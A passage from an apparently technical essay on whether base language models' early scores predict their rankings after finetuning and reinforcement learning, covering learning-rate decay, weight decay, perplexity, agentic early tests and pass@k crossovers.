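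| Setting | Before finetuning | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B with midtraining | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B with midtraining | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with midtraining | −0.3 | +1.4 |

In all six settings, a developer who picked the best base model would have missed the best finetuned one. The individual differences are small, and the base averages are noisy: two of the 1B models had almost the same validation loss but differed by 2.4 points on the base tests. But the constant-rate models also had a clearly higher validation loss in every setting, so their weakness before finetuning is probably not just noise. They also did better after finetuning in all six settings, which is unlikely to be luck, although some of the settings share the same pretraining.

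In Yano and colleagues' tables, Kendall's tau between the base test scores and the finetuned scores is −0.10 for the seven 8B models without midtraining, so the base scores were of no use for choosing a schedule. Validation loss was a better guide, especially among models with similar schedules. For the six models with decaying schedules, tau between the ranking by loss and the finetuned ranking is 0.8. Adding the constant-rate model, which has the worst loss but the best finetuned score, lowers it to 0.29.

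With midtraining, ranking the eight 8B models by base score agrees fairly well with their order after finetuning, with a tau of 0.71. But after finetuning, the best base model, which had trained at a constant learning rate and then decayed to zero during midtraining, scored 2.5 points below the model without any decay. Developers usually keep only the best model, so choosing by base score can lead them to keep the wrong one even when the ranking is right about most pairs.

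Omitting decay altogether may be unnecessary. For 60-million-parameter models, Watts and colleagues found that a decay phase covering 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but the shortest one they tried, 5%, gave the best combination of learning and forgetting on StarCoder, a collection of program code. Raising the peak learning rate above the value that was best for the base model also helped.

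They also tried SAM on a larger model, OLMo-2-1B, which had already been pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. They midtrained two copies on another 50 billion tokens, one with the standard optimizer and one with SAM. Before finetuning, the standard copy averaged 43.2 on a suite of benchmarks and the SAM copy 42.9. They then finetuned both copies until they fitted the new data equally well, so that the copies gained about the same amount and differed mainly in how much they forgot. On the same benchmarks, the SAM copy lost 31% less after finetuning on mathematics problems from MetaMath and 35% less after Tulu 3, enough to put it ahead. But the copies were only 0.3 points apart before finetuning, so this is closer to breaking a tie than to reversing a ranking. They also contradict themselves about MusicPile, a collection of texts on music. They count it among the successes in the results section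 but concede in the conclusion that SAM did not reduce forgetting there.

### Weight decay

Overtraining and learning-rate decay seem to act mainly through forgetting. Another pretraining setting, weight decay, affects how much a model gains. In AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, each step first moves the weights θ to reduce the loss and then shrinks them slightly:

θ′ = θ − γ · m / (√v + ε)

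new θ = θ′ − γ · λ · θ

Here γ is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), v is a running average of its square, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and λ is the weight decay. Developers commonly use λ = 0.1, which shrinks every weight by 0.004% per step at a learning rate of 0.0004. At the same learning rate, λ = 1 shrinks every weight by 0.04% per step.

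For *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues pretrained models with different values of λ. They used the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 designs and trained on either 20 tokens per parameter (roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computing) or 140. They then finetuned each model separately on each of six datasets of worked-out reasoning in mathematics, medicine and other subjects, and tested it on the matching task. The table shows the best value of λ by each criterion.

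| Design | Tokens per parameter | λ with the lowest pretraining loss | λ with the best finetuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the value that gave the best results after finetuning was higher than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss. The exception, Llama-2-4B, is weak evidence that the difference disappears with size, because Han and colleagues tried only three values there (0, 0.1 and 1.0), and a finer search might have found different best values for the two criteria.

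The last row shows the clearest reversal. Models pretrained with weight decay (λ) of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 had pretraining losses of 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706, and scored 61%, 60% and 56% on five common-sense and science benchmarks. After finetuning on the reasoning tasks, both models with higher weight decay did better than the λ = 0.1 model, including the one that had started five points behind it. Han and colleagues call the improvement noticeable but plot the finetuned scores without giving the numbers, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

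The conflict is milder at 20 tokens per parameter, where base accuracy was the same or slightly higher with more weight decay (50% at λ = 1.0 against 49% at 0.1 for OLMo-2-1B). A developer who looked at benchmarks instead of loss would not have been misled. The evidence that weight decay can reverse the order of benchmark scores therefore comes from one group of four models. Han and colleagues took the λ = 0.1 model in that group from an earlier project and trained the other three themselves, so the runs may differ in more than weight decay.

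Han and colleagues suggest three reasons why weight decay might help. First, it makes information easier to extract from a model's internal representations. A linear classifier trained on those representations identified the sentiment or topic of a text more accurately when the model had trained with higher weight decay. Finetuning might then only have to connect existing representations to the new task. Second, it simplifies attention. A weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the effective number of dimensions in the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which. Third, it narrows the gap between loss on the training text and loss on new text, a sign that the model has memorised less. Han and colleagues varied weight decay but not these three properties, and they say that the evidence for the mechanisms is only correlational.

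Models that learned the new tasks best sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities, so a higher score on the finetuning task does not guarantee a better model overall.

### Better finetuning and larger models

These reversals could come from careless finetuning, which would be a reason to keep trusting base scores. Rofin and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They finetuned four 1-billion-parameter models at different learning rates and compared them when they fitted the finetuning data equally well. The models finetuned at lower rates had kept more of their general abilities. They argue that halving the size of a step halves the drift in the model's representations but keeps more than half of the improvement in loss, so many small steps reach the same loss with less drift. They recommend the lowest rate at which the model still learns the task.

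Every run still forgot something, and Rofin and colleagues measured how well the models fitted the finetuning data but did not test them on new examples of the task. Springer and colleagues had found that very low learning rates delay overtraining but worsen results on the finetuning task. Careless finetuning does not explain the other experiments as easily. Yano and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every model, and the constant schedule still gave the best results. Han and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B models pretrained with four levels of weight decay and finetuned them under 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and finetuning weight decay. The models pretrained with higher weight decay did better even when each model had its own best combination. But Han and colleagues ran this check only at 20 tokens per parameter, and not in the group with the clearest reversal.

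The evidence on scale is mixed. Overtraining did not appear at 7 billion parameters, but the advantage of a constant learning rate was larger at 8 billion than at 1 billion in both of Yano and colleagues' comparisons, with and without midtraining. None of these studies tested models larger than 8 billion parameters. Han and colleagues think that for very large models with long training, a much lower pretraining loss may outweigh any advantage in plasticity. All of these experiments used supervised finetuning, so they don't show whether the same reversals occur when developers follow it with reinforcement learning.

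If a base model shows signs of fragility and plasticity, a developer could measure those signs along with its score. In Yano and colleagues' 1B models, sharpness before finetuning correlated at −0.71 with the score afterwards, though with only seven schedules this falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Han and colleagues found that the accuracy of their linear classifiers correlated strongly with performance after finetuning, again among models that differed mainly in weight decay.

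## How well early measurements predict the later order

Researchers have tested sharpness and linear classifiers as predictors only on small groups of similar models, and developers rarely use either to choose a base model. Developers usually look at perplexity or scores on standard tests. Newer methods measure how often a base model picks the better of two answers, or whether it can finish a task that another model has begun. Agreement between these measurements and scores after post-training has ranged from worse than chance to nearly perfect, and much of that variation depends on how different the models were to begin with.

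### From correlations to pairs

Most of the studies report a correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line when one plots later scores against early ones, and Spearman's rho is the same calculation on ranks. Both run from −1 to 1, like Kendall's tau, but neither shows directly how often the better base model becomes the better finetuned one. If the two sets of scores jointly follow a normal distribution, Pearson's r gives the share of pairs that keep their order:

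share = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

When the correlation between early and later measurements is 0, 50% of pairs keep their order. Even at a correlation of 0.6, only 70% do and three pairs in ten change places, while at 0.9 the share that keep their order rises to 86%.

### Perplexity among models of one size

Larger models have lower perplexity and also do better after finetuning, so perplexity ranks base models of different sizes fairly well, as the train-before-test results showed. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) compared models of the same size. They continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 50 ways, varying the objective, the proportions of the text sources, and the filtering and labelling of the text. They then finetuned every variant separately on question sets for three kinds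 of task: commonsense reasoning, answering with the help of retrieved passages, and answering from memory.

The 50 variants form 1,225 pairs. The table shows how often each early measurement favoured the variant that did better after finetuning.

| Early measurement | Commonsense | With passages | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, predicting the next token | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% |
| Perplexity, filling gaps | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
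| Few-shot score, commonsense | 57.3% | 56.9% | 52.5% |
| Few-shot score, with passages | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% |
| Few-shot score, from memory | 43.7% | 44.7% | 46.7% |

On all three tasks, ordinary perplexity correctly predicted which of two variants would do better after finetuning less than half the time. Noise can't explain this, because it would push the figure towards 50%, and perplexity was wrong even more often when the variants' finetuned scores were far apart. The likely cause is the mix of training objectives. Several variants had trained wholly or partly on filling gaps, which does little for next-token prediction but can help after finetuning, much as in Wang and colleagues' masked encoder-decoder. Perplexity measured on gap-filling instead reflected what those variants had learned. The result is therefore strong evidence against using perplexity to compare models with different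 objectives. It is much weaker evidence about models that share an objective, and validation loss predicted the finetuned order well among Yano and colleagues' decaying learning-rate schedules.

Zeng and colleagues report that their better predictors cut the error rate by more than half compared with perplexity, but perplexity is a bad baseline here, which makes the result less impressive. Always picking the variant with the worse perplexity would have been right 67%, 62% and 65% of the time, which would already remove between 39% and 50% of the errors.

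The number of pairs also makes the percentages look more precise than they are. If the 1,225 pairs were independent, a figure near 50% would have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. But each variant appears in 49 pairs, and with only 50 variants the standard error is about 5 points, so anything between roughly 40% and 60% is hard to tell from guessing. Two of the three few-shot scores fall in this range, including, surprisingly, the one that uses few-shot answers from memory to predict finetuned answers from memory. Models of this size may recall so few answers unaided that the variants' early scores hardly differ.

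### Scores on standard tests

Developers often use base models to choose between collections of training text, and the models they compare then share a training objective. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained causal decoders with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, program code and reference material. They tested the models on 20 benchmarks before and after finetuning them all on Tulu-v2-mix, a collection of instructions. For each benchmark, they computed Pearson's r between the two accuracies across the nine mixtures.

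The correlation between early and later scores averaged about 0.5 for the smaller models and 0.6 for the larger ones. The highest correlations were on science and commonsense tests. The correlations for WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and MultiRC, a reading test, stayed below 0.3 at both sizes. For the smaller models, the correlations were negative for MNLI (−0.34) and for WinoGrande, a commonsense test (−0.31).

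Fan and colleagues think the unreliable tests require a fine understanding of language that instruction finetuning reorganises. A floor effect seems at least as likely, since many of these tests offer only two or three options and models this small may score mostly near chance. The MNLI score of Sun and Dredze's base model also stayed flat.

Nine mixtures are also too few to judge a single benchmark. By the usual approximation, a measured r of 0.6 among nine models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9, and −0.31 with anything from −0.8 to 0.45. The averages are more reliable, though all 20 benchmarks rest on the same nine models at each size. I therefore trust the finding that prediction is middling overall much more than the list of which benchmarks predict well or badly. The apparent improvement from 0.5 to 0.6 with size is too small to rely on.

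A high early score on one test also poorly predicts later scores on similar tests. In the science group, the average correlation between the early score on one benchmark and the later score on a different one was −0.15 for the smaller models and 0.25 for the larger. Results also did not always hold across model sizes. Replacing general web text with text filtered for educational value raised base-model scores on tests of inference between sentences by 5.0 points at 240 million parameters but lowered them by 4.4 at 1 billion. A developer who tested only the smaller model would have wrongly expected the filtered text to raise the larger model's scores, even before finetuning.

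Standard tests can also fail when the later task is of a different kind. Li and colleagues found only a weak correlation between base models' accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests such as MMLU and the finished models' scores on HealthBench, which grades open-ended medical advice.

In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) looked up or measured how well the finished versions of ten public base models did on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. A model has to fix each problem by working as an agent, running commands and editing files over many steps. The table shows how well the base models' scores on ordinary programming tests predicted how their finished versions ranked on SWE-bench Verified.

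| Test of the base model | What the model does | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| RepoBench | Completes code using other files in a project | 0.83 |
| CRUXEval, output | Predicts what a program will return | 0.76 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solves competition problems | 0.46 |
| CRUXEval, input | Finds an input that gives a certain output | 0.39 |
| MBPP | Writes short functions | 0.09 |
| HumanEval | Writes short functions | −0.39 |

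With ten models, rho has to exceed about 0.65 in either direction to reach conventional significance, so HumanEval's negative value is best read as no evidence of a relationship. RepoBench was the best predictor of the six, perhaps because it resembles work on a real project. Yu and colleagues suggest that the short-function tests failed because the models' scores are close together, between 67.2 and 86.0 on MBPP. That explanation seems weaker, because RepoBench scores are even closer together, between 73.2 and 82.8.

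### Picking the better answer

A base model may recognise a good answer before it can write one. Li and colleagues used this idea to build a test from four benchmarks of open-ended work, which cover medical advice, legal and financial analysis, complex instructions, and creative writing. Each benchmark grades answers against a list of criteria. One language model wrote two answers of similar length, one that met all the criteria and one that failed between one and five of them, and a second model checked both. The base model saw two solved examples and then had to choose the better answer.

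For 16 base models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the share of correct choices correlated at more than 0.9 with the instruction-tuned versions' scores on the same benchmarks. The wide range of model sizes cannot fully explain this correlation, because knowledge tests such as MMLU were much worse predictors. However, the new test has an advantage over MMLU because its questions and criteria come from the benchmarks it is used to predict.

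Guessing would earn 50%, yet the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 41.4% on the easier pairs, and seven of the 16 models scored below 50% on the legal and financial ones. With thousands of pairs, that is too many errors to be bad luck. Either these models tended to pick the worse answers or, more plausibly, they often failed to give a usable choice after a prompt of many thousands of tokens. In the second case, the test partly measures how well a model handles long prompts and the answer format, rather than how well it recognises quality. That may still be a useful predictor.

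Yu and colleagues used a program instead of a language model to decide which answers were right. They recorded strong agents fixing software problems and reran the project's tests after every change to the code. They called the first change that made the tests pass the "decisive step." They then gave the base models everything up to that point and measured their response in several ways.

One measurement is the bits-per-byte of the successful change, which is low when the model assigns that change a high probability. Another is a four-way choice between the successful change and three that failed the same tests. With recordings from DeepSWE, a separate set of programming tasks, bits-per-byte had a rho of 0.96 with the later SWE-bench ranking, and the choice test had a rho of 0.87. The choice test put 39 of the 45 pairs of models in the correct order. When Yu and colleagues used cloze scoring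 instead of lettered options, rho for the choice test fell to 0.67.

### Finishing a task that another model began

The most direct early test would be to let a base model attempt the whole task. When Yu and colleagues gave six base models only the description of each software problem, five fixed none. These five included DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose finished version fixed 80.6%, the highest of the six. The exception was Qwen3.5-35B, which fixed 20.2%, although its finished version ranks fourth. Yu and colleagues attribute its success to familiarity with the format in which agents work.

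Yu and colleagues therefore had each base model take over somebody else's work at the decisive step, with up to three steps to finish the job, and scored it by pass@k. With 32 attempts on DeepSWE problems, the scores put 41 of the 45 pairs of models in their later order, tied two and reversed two. Both reversals involved Kimi K2 and a model whose later score was within about two points of Kimi K2's.

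More attempts did not always improve the prediction. On problems from SWE-bench Verified itself, rho fell from 0.99 with 16 attempts to 0.91 with 32, because the best models were approaching the maximum score and had become harder to tell apart. Formatting also still caused failures. In a trial on eight problems, the model produced a usable command only 27% of the time, and writing the command's opening characters for it raised this to 50%.

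Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, gave base models much less help. They supplied only the first three steps of another model's attempt, which typically explore the project, and left the base model to find and fix the problem. They wrote the record of the work in a mix of headings and tags that resembles pretraining documents. On a sample of 100 SWE-bench problems, Qwen3.5-35B solved 33% in this format and 4% in JSON, a stricter data format. On the full benchmark it solved 34%, compared with the 20% that Yu and colleagues measured without a head start.

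Qin and colleagues tested six base models, whose success rates ranged from 7% to 38%. When they switched to a different agent program (the software that passes the model's commands to the computer), 13 of the 15 pairs of models kept their order. The two pairs that swapped were the top two models and the bottom two, and the models in each pair were nearly tied.

The method also picked up differences between checkpoints that standard tests missed. In the later part of three pretraining stages of an in-house model, the model's average on standard benchmarks moved by no more than 0.25 points, while its success rate as an agent rose by 1.1 to 4.4 points. Qin and colleagues don't report finetuned scores for these checkpoints, so it's unclear whether such small differences predict performance after finetuning. The largest rise overall, from 10% to 27%, came in the stage that introduced agent recordings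 and longer contexts. Early agent scores therefore probably reflect practice as well as ability, like the scores on lettered questions that train-before-test corrected.

### The same finetuning for every model

Finished public models differ in their post-training as well as in their base models. In Qin and colleagues' tests, the base models of MiMo-V2.5 and Qwen3.5-35B solved 38% and 34% of SWE-bench Verified, while the finished versions solved 74% and 49%. MiMo's lead grew from under four points to 25, and there is no way to tell how much of the increase came from its base model and how much from its developers' later training. Scores for the same finished model also vary. Yu and colleagues list a published result of 69.2% for the finished Qwen model, 20 points above what Qin and colleagues measured with their own setup.

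Controlled experiments use the same finetuning recipe for every model, but they have been very small. Qin and colleagues finetuned four of their base models on the same 70,000 examples, and the models ranked in the same order afterwards as before.

| Model | Solved before finetuning | Solved after finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4% | 19.6% |
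| Gemma4-26B | 7.1% | 18.7% |

A random ranking of four models would match any given order one time in 24. But the last two models were almost tied before finetuning and had swapped places in the other agent program, so it is fairer to ignore their order. A random ranking would put the top two in the right order, ahead of the rest, one time in 12. Qin and colleagues treat the result as a consistency check and do not claim that their test fully predicts performance after post-training.

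The table also shows that the order came close to changing. Qwen3-30B gained 12 points and Qwen3.5-9B gained 3, narrowing the gap between them from 14.5 points to 5. These gains are not purely the effect of training, because the models had a head start only on the early test. Still, the weaker models were catching up, and longer finetuning might have closed the remaining gap.

Yu and colleagues finetuned three of their ten base models on the same 16.8 billion tokens. Nemotron-3-Nano then solved 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified, Nemotron-3-Super 53.1% and Qwen3.5-35B 61.2%, the same order as their public versions. All three early measurements predicted this order when they were built from recordings of SWE-Pro tasks. But when they were built from the DeepSWE recordings, bits-per-byte and the four-way choice each ranked one pair of models in the wrong order.

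A random ordering of three models has a one-in-six chance of being correct, so a perfect match on three models is weak evidence. In Yu and colleagues' results, the four-way choice built from SWE-Pro ranked these three models perfectly, but its rank correlation (rho) across all ten public models was only 0.61. Bits-per-byte from DeepSWE had a rho of only 0.50 on the three models but 0.96 on the ten.

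Li and colleagues ran the only one of these controlled comparisons that used reinforcement learning. They trained three Qwen base models for 200 steps on HealthBench, with rewards based on its grading criteria. Qwen2.5-14B finished first, Qwen3-4B second and Qwen2.5-7B third, as their test of choosing between answers had predicted. A random guess would again have had a one-in-six chance of getting the order right, but neither size nor release date would have produced it. Ranking by size would have put Qwen2.5-7B ahead of Qwen3-4B, and ranking by release date would have put Qwen3-4B first.

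If the three experiments were independent, chance would produce all three matches only about once in 430 times, so it is reasonable to think these early measurements carry some information about the order under equal finetuning. This calculation assumes the researchers would have reported a failure just as readily, and it doesn't show whether early measurements can predict the order of models that start close together.

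### Similar and dissimilar models

When models differ greatly in strength, almost any sensible measurement appears to predict their later order well. The clearest example is APTBench, an earlier test of base models' potential as agents, which some of the same researchers produced as Qin and colleagues' work. Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of its software questions and judged 43% of them invalid. One question offered the same sentence as options A and C but accepted only A. Yet the average score on the software part predicted the later SWE-bench order of the ten public models with a rho of 0.88, slightly better than Yu and colleagues' own four-way choice. A measure of word overlap on research tasks in Chinese reached 0.99. That was the best of 21 figures from APTBench, so some luck is involved, but word overlap probably doesn't measure skill at repairing software. It more likely tracks the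 models' general strength, which differs enough among these ten to predict their order.

The effect of range has a simple formula. Suppose that later scores follow a straight line through the early scores, with scatter of a constant size around it. If the early scores of a new group are only a fraction u as spread out, the correlation changes from r to

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 for complex instructions, which corresponds to about 86% of pairs of models being in the right order. If the models were a quarter as spread out but the scatter stayed the same, the correlation would drop to 0.48 and the share of pairs in the right order to 66%. If they were a tenth as spread out, the correlation would be 0.21 and the share 57%. The real decline could be gentler, because similar models that receive identical finetuning may scatter less.

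The published results follow the same pattern. The figures for Fan and colleagues and for Li and colleagues are converted from their correlations, and the others are direct counts or are calculated from Kendall's tau.

| Models compared | Early measurement | Pairs in the same order later |
|---|---|---|
| 16 similar checkpoints (Luan and colleagues) | Few-shot scores, better prompt | 63% |
| 9 data mixtures at 1 billion parameters (Fan and colleagues) | The same benchmark | about 70% |
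| 50 variants at 1 billion parameters (Zeng and colleagues) | Few-shot scores with passages | 70–77% |
| 16 models, 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters (Li and colleagues) | Choosing the better answer | about 86% |
| 10 public models (Yu and colleagues) | Finishing a task | 91% |

The rows use different measurements as well as different ranges, but Zeng and colleagues showed the effect of range within a single experiment. They sorted their pairs of variants by how far apart the two were after finetuning. The few-shot score with passages correctly predicted the better variant about half the time in the closest fifth of pairs, no better than guessing, and about 90% of the time in the most distant fifth.

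The early order of models is likely to hold when they are far apart, share a pretraining objective and have had similar practice, and when the early test resembles the later task. It is unreliable when any of these conditions fails, and for nearly equal models it may be almost useless even when the others hold. Most of the resulting mistakes matter little, because the models confused end up performing almost equally well. The serious mistakes occur when a measurement systematically ranks the wrong kind of model higher, as perplexity did among Zeng and colleagues' variants.

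For a developer with many similar candidates, early scores are better suited to drawing up a shortlist than to picking a winner. Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier to combine their five measurements, and it ordered about 75% of pairs correctly. It always ranked the variant that turned out best after finetuning among its top seven or eight, though not always first.

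## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or releases existing ones

A correct ranking of base models doesn't show how much their scores will rise with training. For reinforcement learning, that depends on where the trained model's solutions come from. If training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it already produces occasionally, the base model's pass@k for a large k is close to the best score the trained model can reach. But if training creates solutions the base model would almost never produce, no test of the base model can show how good the trained model will be.

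Suppose a base model solves a problem with probability 0.01 per attempt. Its pass@1 is 1%, and its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If training then raises the success rate per attempt to 90%, the original pass@1 underestimated the trained model's success rate by 89 points, but the original pass@256 was about right. With a starting probability of 0.0001, pass@256 is only 2.5%, and reaching 90% after training would look like a new ability.

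A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so no solution is entirely absent. Calling a solution "new" can only mean that it was previously too rare to find in the number of samples a tester can draw. Even 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%.

### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, which other researchers had trained on GSM8K and MATH with GRPO. They tested the models before and after this training on six benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested models on programming and on problems about images, but the starting models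 for those tests had already had some post-training.

The trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

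Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH. The table shows the results as training continued.

| Model | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Unseen problems, pass@1 | Unseen problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
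| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Longer training raised pass@1 and lowered pass@256. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Their results support the first conclusion better than the second. With three of the six training algorithms they tried, the trained model matched or slightly exceeded the base model on the unseen problems at 256 attempts. On MATH500, all six trained models scored between 96.4 and 97.4, slightly above the base model's 96.2.

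The table also shows that this ceiling is loose. The base model's pass@256 on unseen problems was 69.1, but pass@1 never rose above 28.3, however long the model was trained. Sampling the base model heavily avoids underestimating the trained model, but it greatly overestimates how well the trained model will do on one try.

The ceiling also does not apply to every kind of post-training. In distillation, developers train a model on solutions written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed clearly above its base model at every k they tried. DeepSeek-R1 had provided solutions that the base model rarely or never found on its own.

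### Which crossings are real

Two pass@k curves can cross by chance, especially when the benchmark is small. *What Broke & Why* reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes, "It does not expand." Those pass@64 scores equal 20/30 and 19/30, so on a test of 30 problems, the whole drop would be one problem.

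Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, uses a stricter test for a crossing. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each k can't establish one. Yang instead computes a single confidence band for the whole curve of differences between the trained and base models, and accepts a crossing only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some smaller k and clearly behind at a larger one. Of nine public models tested on a pool of 1,000 problems, with the usual limits on answer length, only one narrowly passed, and none did after a correction for testing nine models at once. The nine included four of the models Yue and colleagues had relied on.

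The length limit can decide the result, because a cut-off answer counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, and DeepScaleR, the version trained further with reinforcement learning, did so in 12.2%. With 32,000 tokens, the figures were 5.6% and 0.4%. On the same problems, the two models' curves did not cross at 8,000 tokens. They crossed at 16,000 and 32,000, but only the crossing at 32,000 had statistical support. The short limit had hidden some of the starting model's ability, which made training look more productive.

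Yang then tested four models on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data, using the long limit and 128 attempts per problem. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their shared starting model at somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. There was no clear evidence of a loss for the two models with 7 billion parameters. This difference may not be due to size, because the larger models had also been trained differently.

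The genuine crossings occur because training raises the model's success rate on some problems and lowers it on others, rather than narrowing its abilities generally. Yang found two AIME problems that the starting model had each solved in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. In a simplified example, if a base model solves two problems with probability 0.01 each, and training moves one to 0.2 and the other to 0.0001, average pass@1 rises from 1% to 10%, while average pass@256 falls from 92% to 51%.

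In Yang's data, training made most hard problems several times easier, but the trained model still fell behind at large k because, on 2–3% of previously solvable problems, it settled on one wrong answer and repeated it. It failed to recover on most of these problems even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from.

Yang also ran a controlled experiment that started from a true base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and used 3,000 new problems and up to 4,096 attempts. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version with supervised finetuning stayed ahead throughout.

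### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The chance that at least one of 1,024 independent random guesses is right is 64%, so a high pass@k on such a test may reflect guessing.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. It compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it. When only the answer had to be correct, the base model caught up as the number of attempts per problem grew. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

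The gap did not appear on MATH500 or AMC23, an easier competition, where the base model reached correct solutions within a few tries, or on Minerva, where training brought no improvement. The method also relies on a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had it judge each solution several times and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. But at large k, one attempt in a thousand judged correct can be enough to count a problem as solved, so a few wrong verdicts can change the result.

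Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read solutions themselves. They took the GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had answered 25 of these, with at least one sound solution for 24, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, the base model had sound solutions to five of the six hardest problems they could judge. These checks are more trustworthy than an automatic judge, but they cover very few problems. Yue and colleagues also found crossings in programming, where an attempt has to pass all the tests and guessing hardly works.

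Wen and colleagues add a theoretical argument that training favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and p the share of attempts with sound reasoning. The average reward is then

μ = p·α + (1 − p)·β

GRPO strengthens attempts that score above the average of their group and weakens those that score below it. As long as α exceeds β, sound attempts score above μ on average and unsound ones below it, so training pushes towards sound reasoning. For example, μ is 0.26 when α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and p = 0.2. The argument is convincing, but it only describes how training strengthens sound solutions that already appear among the samples. If p is zero, training has no sound solutions to strengthen. The argument therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning creates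 new solutions, and Yue and colleagues could accept it.

### Changing only how the base model is sampled

If training mostly shifts probability towards solutions the base model already favours, a better way of sampling should achieve much the same without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this. Ordinary sampling produces an answer x with the probability p(x) that the model gives it. Their method, power sampling, aims to produce it with probability proportional to

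p(x)^α, with α = 4

which makes likely answers much likelier and unlikely ones much rarer.

Testers already do something similar when they lower the temperature, which raises the probabilities of individual tokens to a power, but the results can differ. Suppose an answer can begin with token A, which has one continuation and a total probability of 0.4, or with token B, which has three continuations with a probability of 0.2 each. With α = 2, lowering the temperature compares 0.4² with 0.6² and picks B 69% of the time. Power sampling compares 0.4² with 3 × 0.2² and picks A 57% of the time, because A leads to the single most likely answer. Power sampling thus tends to avoid tokens that are likely only because they have many unlikely continuations.

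Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, since that would require adding up all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes part of an answer, the software picks a random position, and the model rewrites everything after it. The software then keeps or rejects the rewrite based on the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new versions, and repeats this as the answer grows. The method doesn't need the right answer or a program to check it, but it generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

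| Single-attempt score | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
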